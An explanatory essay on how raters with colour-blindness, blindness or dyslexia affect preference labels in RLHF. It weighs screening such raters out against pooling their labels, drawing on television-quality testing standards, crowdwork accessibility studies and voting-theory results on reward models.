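# Raters who perceive model outputs differently, and what preference learning should do with their labels

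## How a rater's perception enters a preference label

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's choices between its outputs. A developer shows a person, called a rater, two answers to the same question, or two images made from the same description, and asks which is better. The recorded choice is a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score that predicts what raters would pick. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that score highly. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

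Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask raters to compare answers because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. This method assumes that the rater takes in both answers, which is only partly true for some raters. A colour-blind man may see one colour in a chart where the designer used two. A blind woman hears the answer through a screen reader, and someone with dyslexia reads it slowly and with effort. A perceptual difference here means any sensory or cognitive difference that changes what a rater takes in from an output, or the effort of taking it in. The dispute is over what developers should do with these raters' labels.

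### From labels to a score

Most reward models rest on an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

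The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An output has a 73% chance if it scores one point higher than the other, and a 95% chance if it scores three points higher. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

To fit the scores, the developer looks for the function r that makes the collected labels as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all of them. In practice r is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The developer then trains the original model to increase that number, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model could exploit weaknesses in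 the learned score without getting any better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the labels directly, so the problem of who gave the labels remains. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on what such labels are supposed to stand for, extends almost all of its analysis to DPO for the same reason.

The formula includes a winner and a loser but no rater. Raj (2026) describes this omission in statistical terms in *PEBS*. The standard pooled likelihood drops the index identifying which annotator gave each judgement, so the fitted model describes an average rater who may not match any real one. Raj is concerned with people who stretch or compress a 0–100 rating scale, but the omission matters just as much when raters perceive outputs differently.

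Suppose someone asks an image model for one red tomato among green ones. One output includes the red tomato, the other shows only green ones, and the two are otherwise equally good. If the red tomato is worth one point of reward to raters who can distinguish it, they choose the correct image 73% of the time. Raters who cannot tell the two shades apart choose it half the time. If they make up 8% of raters, the correct image wins about 71% of all comparisons, and the reward gap that best fits the data shrinks from 1 to 0.91. Nothing in the fitted model shows why the reward for the correct colour fell.

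### How much people still label

AI judges now supply many of the labels that people used to give, and they are far cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, priced a human preference label at about $1.30 and a synthetic example, including the conversation, at one to two cents. They then trained three small open models on the data each budget would buy. For training helpful assistants, synthetic data did as well as human data or better at every budget up to $1,000. Human labels caught up only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. For summarising text, they never caught up. Another AI judge scored the finished models, so the experiment partly measures how highly an AI rates models trained on AI labels.

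Some developers collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its rewards from an existing public reward model. Others still pay people for labels. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" first among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers. The leading laboratories have not made public how they mix the two sources, and Lambert describes the balance as unknown.

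Judges are also still checked against human labels. Banerjee and colleagues had two of the paper's authors label 50 comparisons for each task, and found that the judge agreed with each of them roughly as often as they agreed with each other. With only two raters, one person's eyesight or reading speed affects half of the human labels.

### From the screen to the button

A model's answer might compare three phone plans, with a heading for each plan, a table of prices, and a chart in which a red line and a green line show how two of the bills grow with use. The model writes text with marks for headings and table cells, and the rating page turns those marks into a layout. Lambert describes designing such pages as more art than science, since there is little research on how small changes to them alter people's behaviour. For example, he says users may think a model is less intelligent if it replies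 too fast.

A rater who uses a screen reader needs more from a page than its visual layout. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people learn about complex charts, tested its chat page repeatedly with a blind co-author. This led to hidden text that makes the screen reader announce "AI is thinking" and then read the reply when it arrives. Each message also got its own heading, so that listeners could jump between messages, and a spoken label naming the speaker. The page kept the listener's place when new content appeared. On a rating page without these features, a blind rater could easily miss that a second answer has arrived.

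The rater takes in the output through a screen reader, software that turns the text of a page into synthesized speech or braille. According to WebAIM's *Designing for Screen Reader Compatibility*, a guide for web developers, a screen reader presents content one item at a time, whereas a sighted person can take in the whole screen almost at once. It announces each heading with its level. It skips an image silently if the page's author has given it no text description, so this rater may not know the chart of phone bills is there. In a table, the listener moves from cell to cell and hears each column's name on entering it only if the author has marked up the table correctly. Without that markup, the cells run together, as in Cal State LA's example of a class timetable, part of which comes out as "09:00, 10:00, Roberts, 210, 1, 10, 9, 13".

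Practised screen reader users often set the voice to 300 words a minute or more, and Houston Christian University's *Screen readers don't read content like you do* notes that they rarely go from top to bottom, preferring to jump between headings, lists and links. But unlike a sighted rater, who can see two answers side by side, they hear one after the other and have to remember the first while listening to the second.

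When judging an answer, ordinary raters already show habits that the instructions do not ask for. Lambert lists a tendency to decide based on the opening, and a preference for length and certain kinds of formatting. A rater who listens to the answer hears the same opening, but experiences its length as minutes of listening and its formatting as a series of announcements.

The rater's last step is to choose a rating. Many pages offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so a rater who found no difference still had to favor one output. In that work, as elsewhere, the developers reduced the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. After that step, a guess by a rater who never heard the chart can't be distinguished from a slight preference by one who studied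 it.

### Four effects behind one label

If the log records that a rater chose a plain paragraph over the phone-plan answer, several quite different things could have happened.

The rater may have been unable to perceive something. People with the common forms of colour-blindness often see red and green as brown or beige, so the two lines in the chart can merge, and the rater then compares the answers without seeing the best thing about one of them. In *Identifying images in the biology literature that are problematic*, Stevens, Winegar and colleagues compared 4,964 images from the biology journal *eLife* with simulations of how they would look to someone with deuteranopia, a form of red-green colour-blindness, and judged 12.8% of them hard to interpret. About 86% of the journal's images contained a pair of colours that might cause trouble, but labels and spacing often kept them readable.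 These are scientific figures, and the judgements come from simulations, so they are only a near analogue of colour-blind raters looking at AI outputs.

A rater may also take in everything in an output but find it hard work. A blind rater can get all the prices from a well-made table, but has to go through it cell by cell and remember the earlier cells. Similarly, a rater with dyslexia may fully understand a dense 400-word answer but mark it down against a short one because it took three times the work. Such labels reflect extra effort that other raters did not need.

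The paragraph may also have been the better answer for this person. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of where blind computer users find help, describes someone who told ChatGPT that they were blind and asked for screen-reader-friendly instructions for sharing an Excel document. The reply included "click the green button". A blind rater who prefers an answer that names the keys to press has perceived both answers correctly and chosen the one that works. Mistakes are also a bigger problem for blind users. A sighted person can often see at once that a button in the instructions does not exist, but blind participants described searching the whole interface with a screen reader to find that out.

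Finally, the choice may mean nothing. A slow reader who is paid per task may finish reading only one answer and then press whichever button is nearer. Much inconsistency also has nothing to do with perception. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among annotators, cites an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Anyone who claims that raters with a perceptual difference are unreliable has to compare their rate of inconsistency with that figure, because comparing it with zero would make it look much worse than it is.

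Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into systematic ones, which a model can learn, and random ones. This helps, but a single label doesn't show which kind of cause is behind it, and even repeated labels can mislead. A colour-blind rater shown the tomato images twice may well give different answers, as a careless rater would, but only the colour-blind rater will be consistent on pairs where colour doesn't matter. Effort is harder to distinguish from real usefulness, since both produce a consistent preference, but one way is to change the presentation. If the rater stops objecting to the table once the screen reader names the column at each cell, the objection was about effort. An objection to "click the green button" from someone who can't see the button would remain whatever the markup, because the instruction isn't useful to them.

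### How many people this concerns

Colour-vision deficiency affects up to 8% of men and 0.5% of women of Northern European descent, and rates are lower in Asian and African populations (Almustanyir, 2025, *A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency*). At the Northern European rates, a team of twenty men and twenty women has about an 83% chance of including at least one colour-blind rater. The developer may not find out by asking raters, because many people do not learn of their condition until adolescence or adulthood.

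Blindness is much rarer. *Estimating the prevalence of visual impairment in the Netherlands* cites global figures for 2020 of 43 million blind people (0.5% of the population) and 295 million with moderate to severe visual impairment (3.7%). WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) gives a figure of 2.2 billion, but that includes people who only need reading glasses. None of these figures measures how many raters use a screen reader. Most people with impaired vision are over 50, and WHO notes that they can have lower rates of employment, so they are probably less common among paid raters than in the population. But some people with good sight also use screen readers, because they have a learning disability or prefer to listen.

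Estimates of how common dyslexia is depend on the cut-off used, because reading ability varies continuously. *Prevalence of Developmental Dyslexia in Primary School Children*, a meta-analysis of studies up to 2021, puts the figure at 7.1%. *Insights into Dyslexia Genetics Research from the Last Two Decades* shows that a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations below the mean includes about 7% of people, while a cut-off of one standard deviation includes about 16%. *Bridging the Gap in Adult Dyslexia Research* reports that adults with dyslexia still have marked trouble with word recognition and reading comprehension after years of practice. Slow reading without a diagnosis is even more common, so a developer who wanted to treat these raters as a separate group would first have to decide whom to include.

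### What a developer can do with the labels

Pooling, the default, means training one reward model on all the labels and ignoring who gave them. Correcting means estimating each rater's bias and noise to recover the one score that all the raters are supposed to share. Conditioning means giving the reward model information about the rater, so that the same output can score differently for different people. Discarding means excluding certain raters or deleting their labels afterwards. This loses almost no information if the label was a guess about two tomatoes, but if it was a blind rater's objection to "click the green button", discarding it may remove the only evidence in the data that the answer fails the person who asked.

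## The case for leaving such raters out

Engineers who test television pictures turn colour-blind people away before the test begins. Their practice is a useful precedent because they use ratings much as RLHF does. Netflix, for example, trains an automatic measure of video quality on viewers' scores, and engineers can then adjust video compression to do well on such a measure. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (Li and Bampis, 2016) points out that the measure's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of those scores.

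### Screening before the test

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has published rules for picture tests since 1974. Engineers call the current edition, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), BT.500. Under these rules, experimenters should generally check before a session that each observer has normal visual acuity, using a Snellen or Landolt eye chart, and normal colour vision, using charts such as Ishihara's, which hide a number among coloured dots. Observers may wear glasses for the acuity test, but the colour vision test has no similar allowance.

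ASTM International, which writes standards for testing materials, is stricter. Its *Standard Guide for Selection, Evaluation, and Training of Observers* (2016) covers people who judge colour, gloss and other aspects of appearance, and tells experimenters to "rule out those with any color- or task-oriented deficiencies". Candidates first read a set of dotted plates, and can be dismissed for misreading too many. They then arrange 85 coloured chips in order of hue. Large errors in one or a few parts of the hue circle indicate abnormal colour vision and are also grounds for dismissal. Small errors all the way round indicate only that the person struggles with fine differences. ASTM accepts that such a person may still be fit to judge larger differences, so it partly matches the observer to the task.

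The reasoning is that a measuring instrument has to register what it measures. ASTM explains that no machine can yet reproduce the brain's part in seeing, so a machine's reading of appearance is useful only as far as it agrees with what observers report. If some of those observers can't tell red from green, a machine calibrated to their reports will understate the difference between the two colors.

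A reward model is calibrated in the same way. In the tomato example, the 8% of raters who could not see the red tomato shrank the reward gap. Collecting more labels would not fix this, because the error comes from who is rating. Leaving those raters out restores the full gap. It also gives slightly better evidence from less data. With 920 labels from people who can see the tomato, the result is 14.0 standard errors from an even split, compared with 13.4 for 1,000 labels from the mixed group.

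The tomato figures are invented, however, and real ones are hard to find. The VQEG eLetter (2014), a newsletter for video quality researchers, reported no known definitive study of how abnormal acuity or colour vision affects ratings. The ITU has not always required screening. Its *Recommendation P.913* (2021), which dealt with internet video, made pre-screening optional. The ITU withdrew P.913 in February 2024 after moving its content into another standard, P.910.

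### Rejecting raters by their scores

An eye chart detects only the problems it tests for, so BT.500 also has a four-step rule for removing observers after the test, based on the scores they gave.

1. For each picture, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the panel's scores, and their kurtosis, m₄ / m₂², where m₂ and m₄ are the averages of the squared and fourth-power distances from the mean. A normal bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few scores far from the rest push it up.
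2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, treat the scores as normal and set limits two standard deviations above and below the mean. Otherwise set the limits at √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations.
3. For each observer, count the scores that reach the upper limit (P) and those that reach the lower one (Q).
4. Remove the observer, with all their scores, if (P + Q) is more than 5% of their scores and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is less than 0.3.

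The last condition holds only when the stray scores are split fairly evenly, with 35% to 65% on each side. If an observer rates 100 pictures and strays on 12, with seven scores too high and five too low, the ratio is 2/12, or 0.17, and the rule removes the observer. The observer would stay if ten were too high and two too low, because the ratio would be 8/12, or 0.67. The rule tends to remove people who stray in both directions and keep those who stray mostly in one, such as generous viewers.

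The same colour-blind observer may therefore be kept in one test and removed from another, depending on the pictures. If the test is about faults in colour, he misses faults that the others see, so his stray scores are all too high and he is kept. If the test also includes pictures whose only merit is better colour, he scores those too low, so his stray scores fall on both sides and he may be removed. This follows from the formula, but showing how often it happens would take a trial with colour-blind observers.

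The rule can also miss a score because it is so far from the others. The ITU recommends the rule only for panels of fewer than 20 or so non-experts. But in a panel of N people, no score can lie more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean. That is 3.6 for 15 people and 4.1 for 19, so no score in such a panel can reach the wider limit of 4.5. If fourteen people give a picture with false colours the worst score and the one colour-blind observer gives it the best, the kurtosis rises to 13, so the wider limit applies and his score does not count as a stray.

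Larger studies also suggest that the rule removes few people. In *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality*, an online experiment from 2018, the rule flagged only 23 raters, or 0.5%. If that crowd resembled the general population, it probably included several times that many colour-blind people. The researchers thought the number was low, so they checked videos that each person had rated twice. About 99% of people rated them consistently at least half the time.

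The rule can even fail to reject viewers whose scores are random. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, describe a dataset in which a software fault had shuffled four viewers' scores. All four exceeded the 5% limit on outlying scores, but the rule kept one because that viewer's outlying scores leaned too far in one direction. They also argue that deleting all of a rejected viewer's scores can be excessive, and prefer to give inconsistent viewers less weight.

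Another rule in BT.500 probably excludes more colour-blind observers. It correlates each person's scores with the panel's average, once using the scores themselves and once using only their order. It excludes anyone whose lower correlation is below a cut-off, which is at most 0.7 or 0.85 depending on the type of test. Scoring every picture a point higher doesn't get a viewer excluded, because it leaves the correlation unchanged. But a viewer who ranks the pictures differently from the panel can fail, whether their scores are above the average, below it, or some of each.

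Researchers still use this approach, and it extends easily to preference labels. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), viewers first scored images, and the researchers excluded from further analysis those whose correlation with the others fell below 0.7. In a second stage, viewers chose between paired images. For each viewer, the researchers estimated a quality scale from everyone else's choices and checked how probable that viewer's choices were on it. They classed viewers with extremely improbable choices as inconsistent. A developer could run the same check with Bradley-Terry scores.

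This check measures reliability by agreement with the majority, so a colour-blind rater guessing about tomatoes and a blind rater who always rejects "click the green button" can both fail it, although only the first is guessing. Even for television, there is little evidence behind such rules. Saupe (2025) notes in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* that the ITU has not evaluated how robust its screening methods are.

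### Is there a preference to record?

A newer argument for leaving labels out, unrelated to eyesight, is that some labels may not reflect preferences at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. RLHF depends on the assumption that a rater has a preference and that the task captures it. Survey researchers have doubted such assumptions since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

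A colour-blind rater shown two tomato images has no preference between them but must still choose one. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude, and recommend excluding it or giving it less weight. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person makes up on the spot from whatever stands out, and from a measurement artifact, where the person misread the task or the page was misleading. For artifacts, they recommend fixing the page or screening the raters.

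Their tests all measure consistency where a real preference should produce it. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items that a rater answers the same way both times. With two options, a share near 0.5 is no better than chance. Framing consistency is the same share for items reworded without changing their meaning, and order consistency is the same share for items whose two outputs have swapped places. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between a rater's answers to different items about the same underlying value. On a 100-point scale, scores within 15 points of each other can count as the same answer.

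Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two public datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 29% of the paired ratings were more than 15 points apart, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

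The most important result on discarding raters comes from PluriHarms. When PluriHarms left out its inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. Those raters had judged prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, so removing them changes the outcome as well as the noise.

The appendix does not show where that number comes from. It describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. If so, discarding the less consistent half of raters changes about one verdict in nine,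 rather than the nearly one in five that the paper reports.

The way the authors measured inconsistency is a problem here, too. For this result, they divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores, rather than counting changed answers to repeated questions. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme can therefore look inconsistent. The authors also leave open whether filtering leads to a better reward model, which is what a developer would want to know.

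They also did not test raters with perceptual differences, and an overall consistency score would probably not identify a colour-blind rater. Suppose raters normally repeat their answer 75% of the time, in line with the 25% inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found, and colour decides one pair in ten. A colour-blind rater who guesses on those pairs would repeat his answer 72.5% of the time overall. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20 repeats, the margin of error on each rater's score is far larger than this 2.5-point difference, so to detect colour-blind raters the developer would have to repeat pairs in which colour matters.

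Still, a consistency check is fairer for this purpose than a correlation with the majority. A blind rater who rejects "click the green button" every time passes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a limitation, because a rater can also apply an odd reading of the instructions consistently, but the check at least keeps minority views in the data. It adds little cost, since they estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They also suggest an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button, which would let a colour-blind rater discard his guesses and keep the rest of his labels, provided he knows what he cannot see.

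### Exclusion that nobody intended

Entry tests are one reason many raters with perceptual differences drop out before anyone has a label to filter. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it selected applicants partly on how well their rankings of outputs agreed with the researchers' own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. A blind applicant who marks down an answer because its table makes no sense when read aloud will disagree with sighted researchers and get a lower score, even though the test wasn't meant to measure eyesight.

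Inaccessible software can also make raters' work worse. In *BSpeak*, Vashistha, Sethi and Anderson (2018) studied 15 blind people who were using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for the first time. The participants met severe barriers, including unlabelled controls and misused headings. On a voice-based site built for blind workers, the same people did transcription tasks faster and more accurately. A developer who judged them by their work on Mechanical Turk would have blamed them for the site's faults.

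Larger surveys find similar problems with other disabilities. Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Accessible Crowdwork?*, interviewed 17 people and surveyed 631 adults with disabilities. They found that task design can exclude disabled workers by accident and damage their online reputations. The damage can last, because people who post tasks often accept only workers with a high approval rate. Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Accessibility of Crowdwork Tasks on Mechanical Turk*, surveyed 1,000 workers and then questioned some of those with disabilities in more depth. Time limits and task presentation often didn't accommodate their needs. All three studies cover online piecework in general, which is similar to preference labelling but not the same, and annotation tools may have improved since.

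Attention checks can go wrong in the same way. A developer might hide an instruction in the middle of a task, such as "choose option B here", to catch people who aren't reading. If the instruction is inside an image with no text description, a screen reader skips it and an attentive blind rater fails. If the instruction asks for the green option, a colour-blind rater may fail. A rater with dyslexia may read the whole page carefully and still misread the instruction.

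Time limits and speed filters can affect both slow and fast raters. Two 400-word answers take eight minutes to read at 100 words a minute, so a five-minute limit removes a slow reader who was doing the job properly. A practised screen reader user listening at 500 words a minute finishes both in 96 seconds, or sooner by jumping between headings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend flagging unusually fast responses for review, and warn that time pressure encourages people to rely on superficial features. The reviewer would need to know that this rater uses a screen reader.

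Excluding people because their equipment failed is sometimes right. The 2018 video study left out 11.5% of its participants because at least three-quarters of their videos had stalled, so they had not seen what the researchers wanted them to judge. A blind rater whose screen reader skips a chart with no text description has not received the whole output either. But unlike a stalled video, a skipped chart usually leaves no record. The developer would have to discover that the page was at fault before removing the rater's label, and it would then make more sense to fix the page.

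Disability law limits how employers can screen raters. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to use tests that tend to screen out disabled people unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers must also choose tests that measure an applicant's skill rather than the effects of an impaired sense, unless the test is meant to measure that sense. Under these rules, a colour-vision test for work that involves judging colours is easier to defend than a general entry test that doesn't work with a screen reader.

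However, the employment part of the Act covers only employers with at least 15 employees, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, says that it does not cover independent contractors. Many raters work as contractors, although being called a contractor does not settle whether someone is legally an employee. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers people with a contract to do work personally, which can include some self-employed people. But under official guidance on that Act, being unable to tell red from green would not normally count as a disability if it had no other effect.

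### When the excluded people are also users

The obvious objection is that a picture test and a chatbot have different purposes. When engineers want to know how faithfully a screen reproduces a red, the right answer does not depend on who is watching, so it makes sense to ask only people who can see the red. But whether an answer about sharing an Excel document is good depends on whether it helps the person who asked, who may be blind. Leaving out blind raters removes some of the people whose reactions the developer is trying to predict.

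The objection has some force even for television. The ITU says its tests are meant to anticipate the reactions of people who might watch the system. Some of those people are colour-blind, and a panel that excludes them can't anticipate their reactions.

A defender of screening can fairly reply that keeping these raters in an ordinary pool hardly helps them. Suppose one rater in a hundred is blind, and that blind raters choose the answer naming the keys to press 95% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. That answer wins 45.5% of comparisons with the blind raters included and 45% without them, so it loses either way. The developer would do better to write the requirement down, for example by telling the model never to identify a button by colour alone when the user is blind, than to rely on the model learning it from a few votes.

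That is a strong argument against relying on the pool, but a weaker one for turning blind raters away. Someone has to discover the requirement before anyone can write it down, and sighted raters will rarely notice what is wrong with "click the green button". A developer could leave blind raters' labels out of the general score and still collect and read them.

The case for leaving raters out is strongest for labels that depend on something the rater can't perceive. If the question is whether an image contains a red tomato, a developer has good reason to ignore the answer of a man who can't see it. But his inability to see the tomato is no reason to ignore his view of which of two emails is more polite. Nor does it justify an entry test that excludes a blind woman because the rating page doesn't work with her screen reader.

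## The case for pooling everyone's labels

Some picture-quality researchers keep the raters whom the ITU's rules exclude. The Laboratory for Image and Video Engineering (LIVE), which has published many of the field's best-known datasets of viewers' ratings, explains its policy on eye tests in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Regarding Visual Screening*. If people fail part of an Ishihara colour test, the laboratory writes, "then yes, we still want them". This is a rare defence of pooling these raters' labels. Most of the argument in AI research concerns people who differ in politics, culture or taste.

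### Why one laboratory stopped testing eyes

LIVE asks raters to wear their glasses but doesn't test their eyesight, except for depth perception when the pictures are 3D. Its main reason is that it wants its models of picture quality to work in the real world, where eyesight varies, so it looks for a cross-section of people who resemble viewers. It would even welcome someone with achromatopsia, who sees no colour at all, and would not need to know about the condition. Eye tests also take time that people could spend rating pictures, and they may make people feel they are taking part in a precise measurement, which could change how they rate.

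LIVE also expects colour-blind raters to change the results very little, because faults in colour usually come with faults in brightness, which these raters can see. It concedes that screening might matter in a study of distortions that affect only colour, but says that quality measures should be able to handle colour-blind viewers there too.

Some older tests support this. Pinson and Janowski (2014), in *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation*, cite an analysis by Cermak and Fay of 114 people and 625 video clips. The ratings of people with poor acuity or colour vision did not differ significantly from everyone else's. But at Northern European rates, only about five of the 114 would be colour-blind, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference. In *Subjective Viewing Testing of MPEG-2* (1994), the researchers kept the scores of colour-deficient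 experts because they saw no obvious difference, but they deleted those of colour-deficient non-experts.

The ITU has since moved towards LIVE's position for some tests. P.910, the standard that absorbed P.913, used to require normal vision, but the 2023 edition, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, lists pre-screening as optional. The ITU waited to combine the two standards until international experts trusted P.913's methods, according to Pinson's *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (2025). Pinson and Janowski think the decision to screen should depend on the test's purpose. Screening may help engineers fine-tune a compression algorithm, but it may be undesirable when a company is weighing a product's costs and benefits. A developer who wants to know which answers users will like is closer to the second case.

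LIVE does not always follow its own rule. In its 2023 study *HDR or SDR?*, conducted at the University of Texas at Austin, all 67 students took and passed the Ishihara test.

### How many colour-blind raters a pool contains

LIVE gives the rate of colour-blindness as about 1% of the population. Almustanyir's rates for people of Northern European descent average 4.25% in a group with equal numbers of men and women. LIVE's figure is closer to the rates in some other populations. *Prevalence of color vision deficiency in Africa*, a meta-analysis, found rates of 2.13% in men and 0.34% in women, or about 1.2% overall. *Frequency of color blindness in pre-employment screening* reports 4% to 6.5% for Chinese and Japanese men.

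A pool of paid raters may contain a higher share of colour-blind people than the general population. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022) reports that 6% of 300 Mechanical Turk workers failed the full Ishihara test. Only 34% of the workers were men, so even Northern European rates of colour blindness predict about 3%. Poor colour on the workers' screens may explain some of the excess.

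The difference between 1% and 4.25% matters for LIVE's argument. The laboratory usually recruits 35 to 60 people, and calls three colour-blind people in one group extremely rare. About 2% of groups of 60 would include three or more at the 1% rate, compared with nearly half at 4.25%. At 1%, a group of 35 also has a 70% chance of including no colour-blind person. The higher rate therefore weakens the claim that these raters are too few to matter, but strengthens the claim that the group resembles the audience.

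LIVE's reasons are also in some tension. It includes these people because they are part of the audience, but it also says in response to critics that people whose poor eyesight can't be corrected with glasses will have a negligible effect on the results, or that outlier rejection will remove their data. If a group's ratings have no effect on the result, the result cannot reflect what that group sees.

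### What dilution does to errors and preferences

Suppose two images differ only in colour. Raters with ordinary colour vision make up 95.75% of the pool and pick image A nine times in ten. The other 4.25% can't see the difference and guess. A's share of the pooled labels is then

0.9575 × 0.9 + 0.0425 × 0.5 = 0.883.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in score is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.883 / 0.117), or 2.02. Without the guessers it would be log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. As in the tomato example, the guesses shrink the gap, here by about 8%, but don't change the order. Random guesses cannot reverse the order, however many people guess, because they only pull A's share towards 50%.

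Suppose the minority can see a difference and prefers B nine times in ten, perhaps because B's colours are easier for them to tell apart. A still gets 86.6% of the labels, and the gap is 1.87. Whether colour-blind people prefer different images would have to be measured, but if they do, pooling their labels gives much the same result as if they had guessed.

Training then makes the loss larger. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats preference labels as votes, gives the formula for an ideally trained model. Training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(β × gap), where β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If the original model produced both images equally often, the odds after training are exp(β × gap).

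| What the 4.25% do | A's share of labels | Score gap | How often the model produces B, β = 1 | How often the model produces B, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the rest | 90.0% | 2.20 | 10.0% | 1 in 59,000 |
| Guess | 88.3% | 2.02 | 11.7% | 1 in 24,000 |
| Prefer B nine times in ten | 86.6% | 1.87 | 13.4% | 1 in 11,000 |

With β at 1, the model produces B as often as raters chose it, but with β at 5 it almost never produces B, even though one person in 23 strongly prefers it. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse.

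So pooling keeps both the minority's errors and its preferences from changing the ranking, except when the choice hardly matters to everyone else. If the majority picks A less than about 51.8% of the time, a 4.25% minority that picks B 90% of the time can change the result to B. This is a point in favour of pooling, since some features that help disabled users make little difference to other people.

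### Why a pooled score can reverse a majority

Pooling can also change the order of outputs when there are more than two. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied labels that depend on information the reward model never receives, which they call hidden context. A rater's eyesight is hidden context in any pooled dataset that does not record it. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average share of the votes in comparisons with the other outputs.

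The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited labels, compares all pairs equally often, and lets the reward model assign any score to any output. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof.

1. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each output, averaged over its opponents, equals the average rate at which raters actually chose it. If the prediction were too low, raising the output's score would improve the fit.
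2. For an output with score r, the predicted average is the mean of σ(r − r(z)) over all the opponents z. This mean rises as r rises, and the same formula applies to every output.
3. An output with a higher actual average must therefore have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters look at the answers and 40% listen to them through a screen reader, a far larger share than in any ordinary pool. They compare a chart without a text description (A), a table with good markup (B) and a long paragraph (C) in pairs, and always choose the one they value more.

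| | A: chart | B: table | C: paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% who look | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the 40% who listen | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean value | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Votes against the other two | 60% and 60% | 40% and 100% | 40% and 0% |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The chart beats each rival by 60% to 40% and has by far the highest mean value. But the table has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the paragraph. The fitted reward model scores the table about 0.31 above the chart, so it predicts that 58% of raters would choose the table over the chart, when only 40% do.

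It's debatable whether this is a failure. The table is of some use to everyone, including the listeners, who can't use the chart at all. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable outputs over divisive ones, which its critics say rewards blandness. Here the compromise gives the listeners an answer they can use even though they are outvoted.

However, that protection depends on the listeners' share of the pool. In this example, the table wins only if they make up more than a third of it, and the chart wins easily if they make up 1% or 4.25%.

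The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If the developer adds more paragraphs like C, the table beats all of them with everyone's vote, which raises its average. With 22 such paragraphs, listeners would need to be only 4.2% of the pool for the table to win, even though nobody's opinion of the chart or the table has changed. This is a practical problem because language models easily produce near-identical answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide what counts as a close resemblance. A program that compares text may score two tables with the same words as almost identical, although only one has the markup that a screen reader needs.

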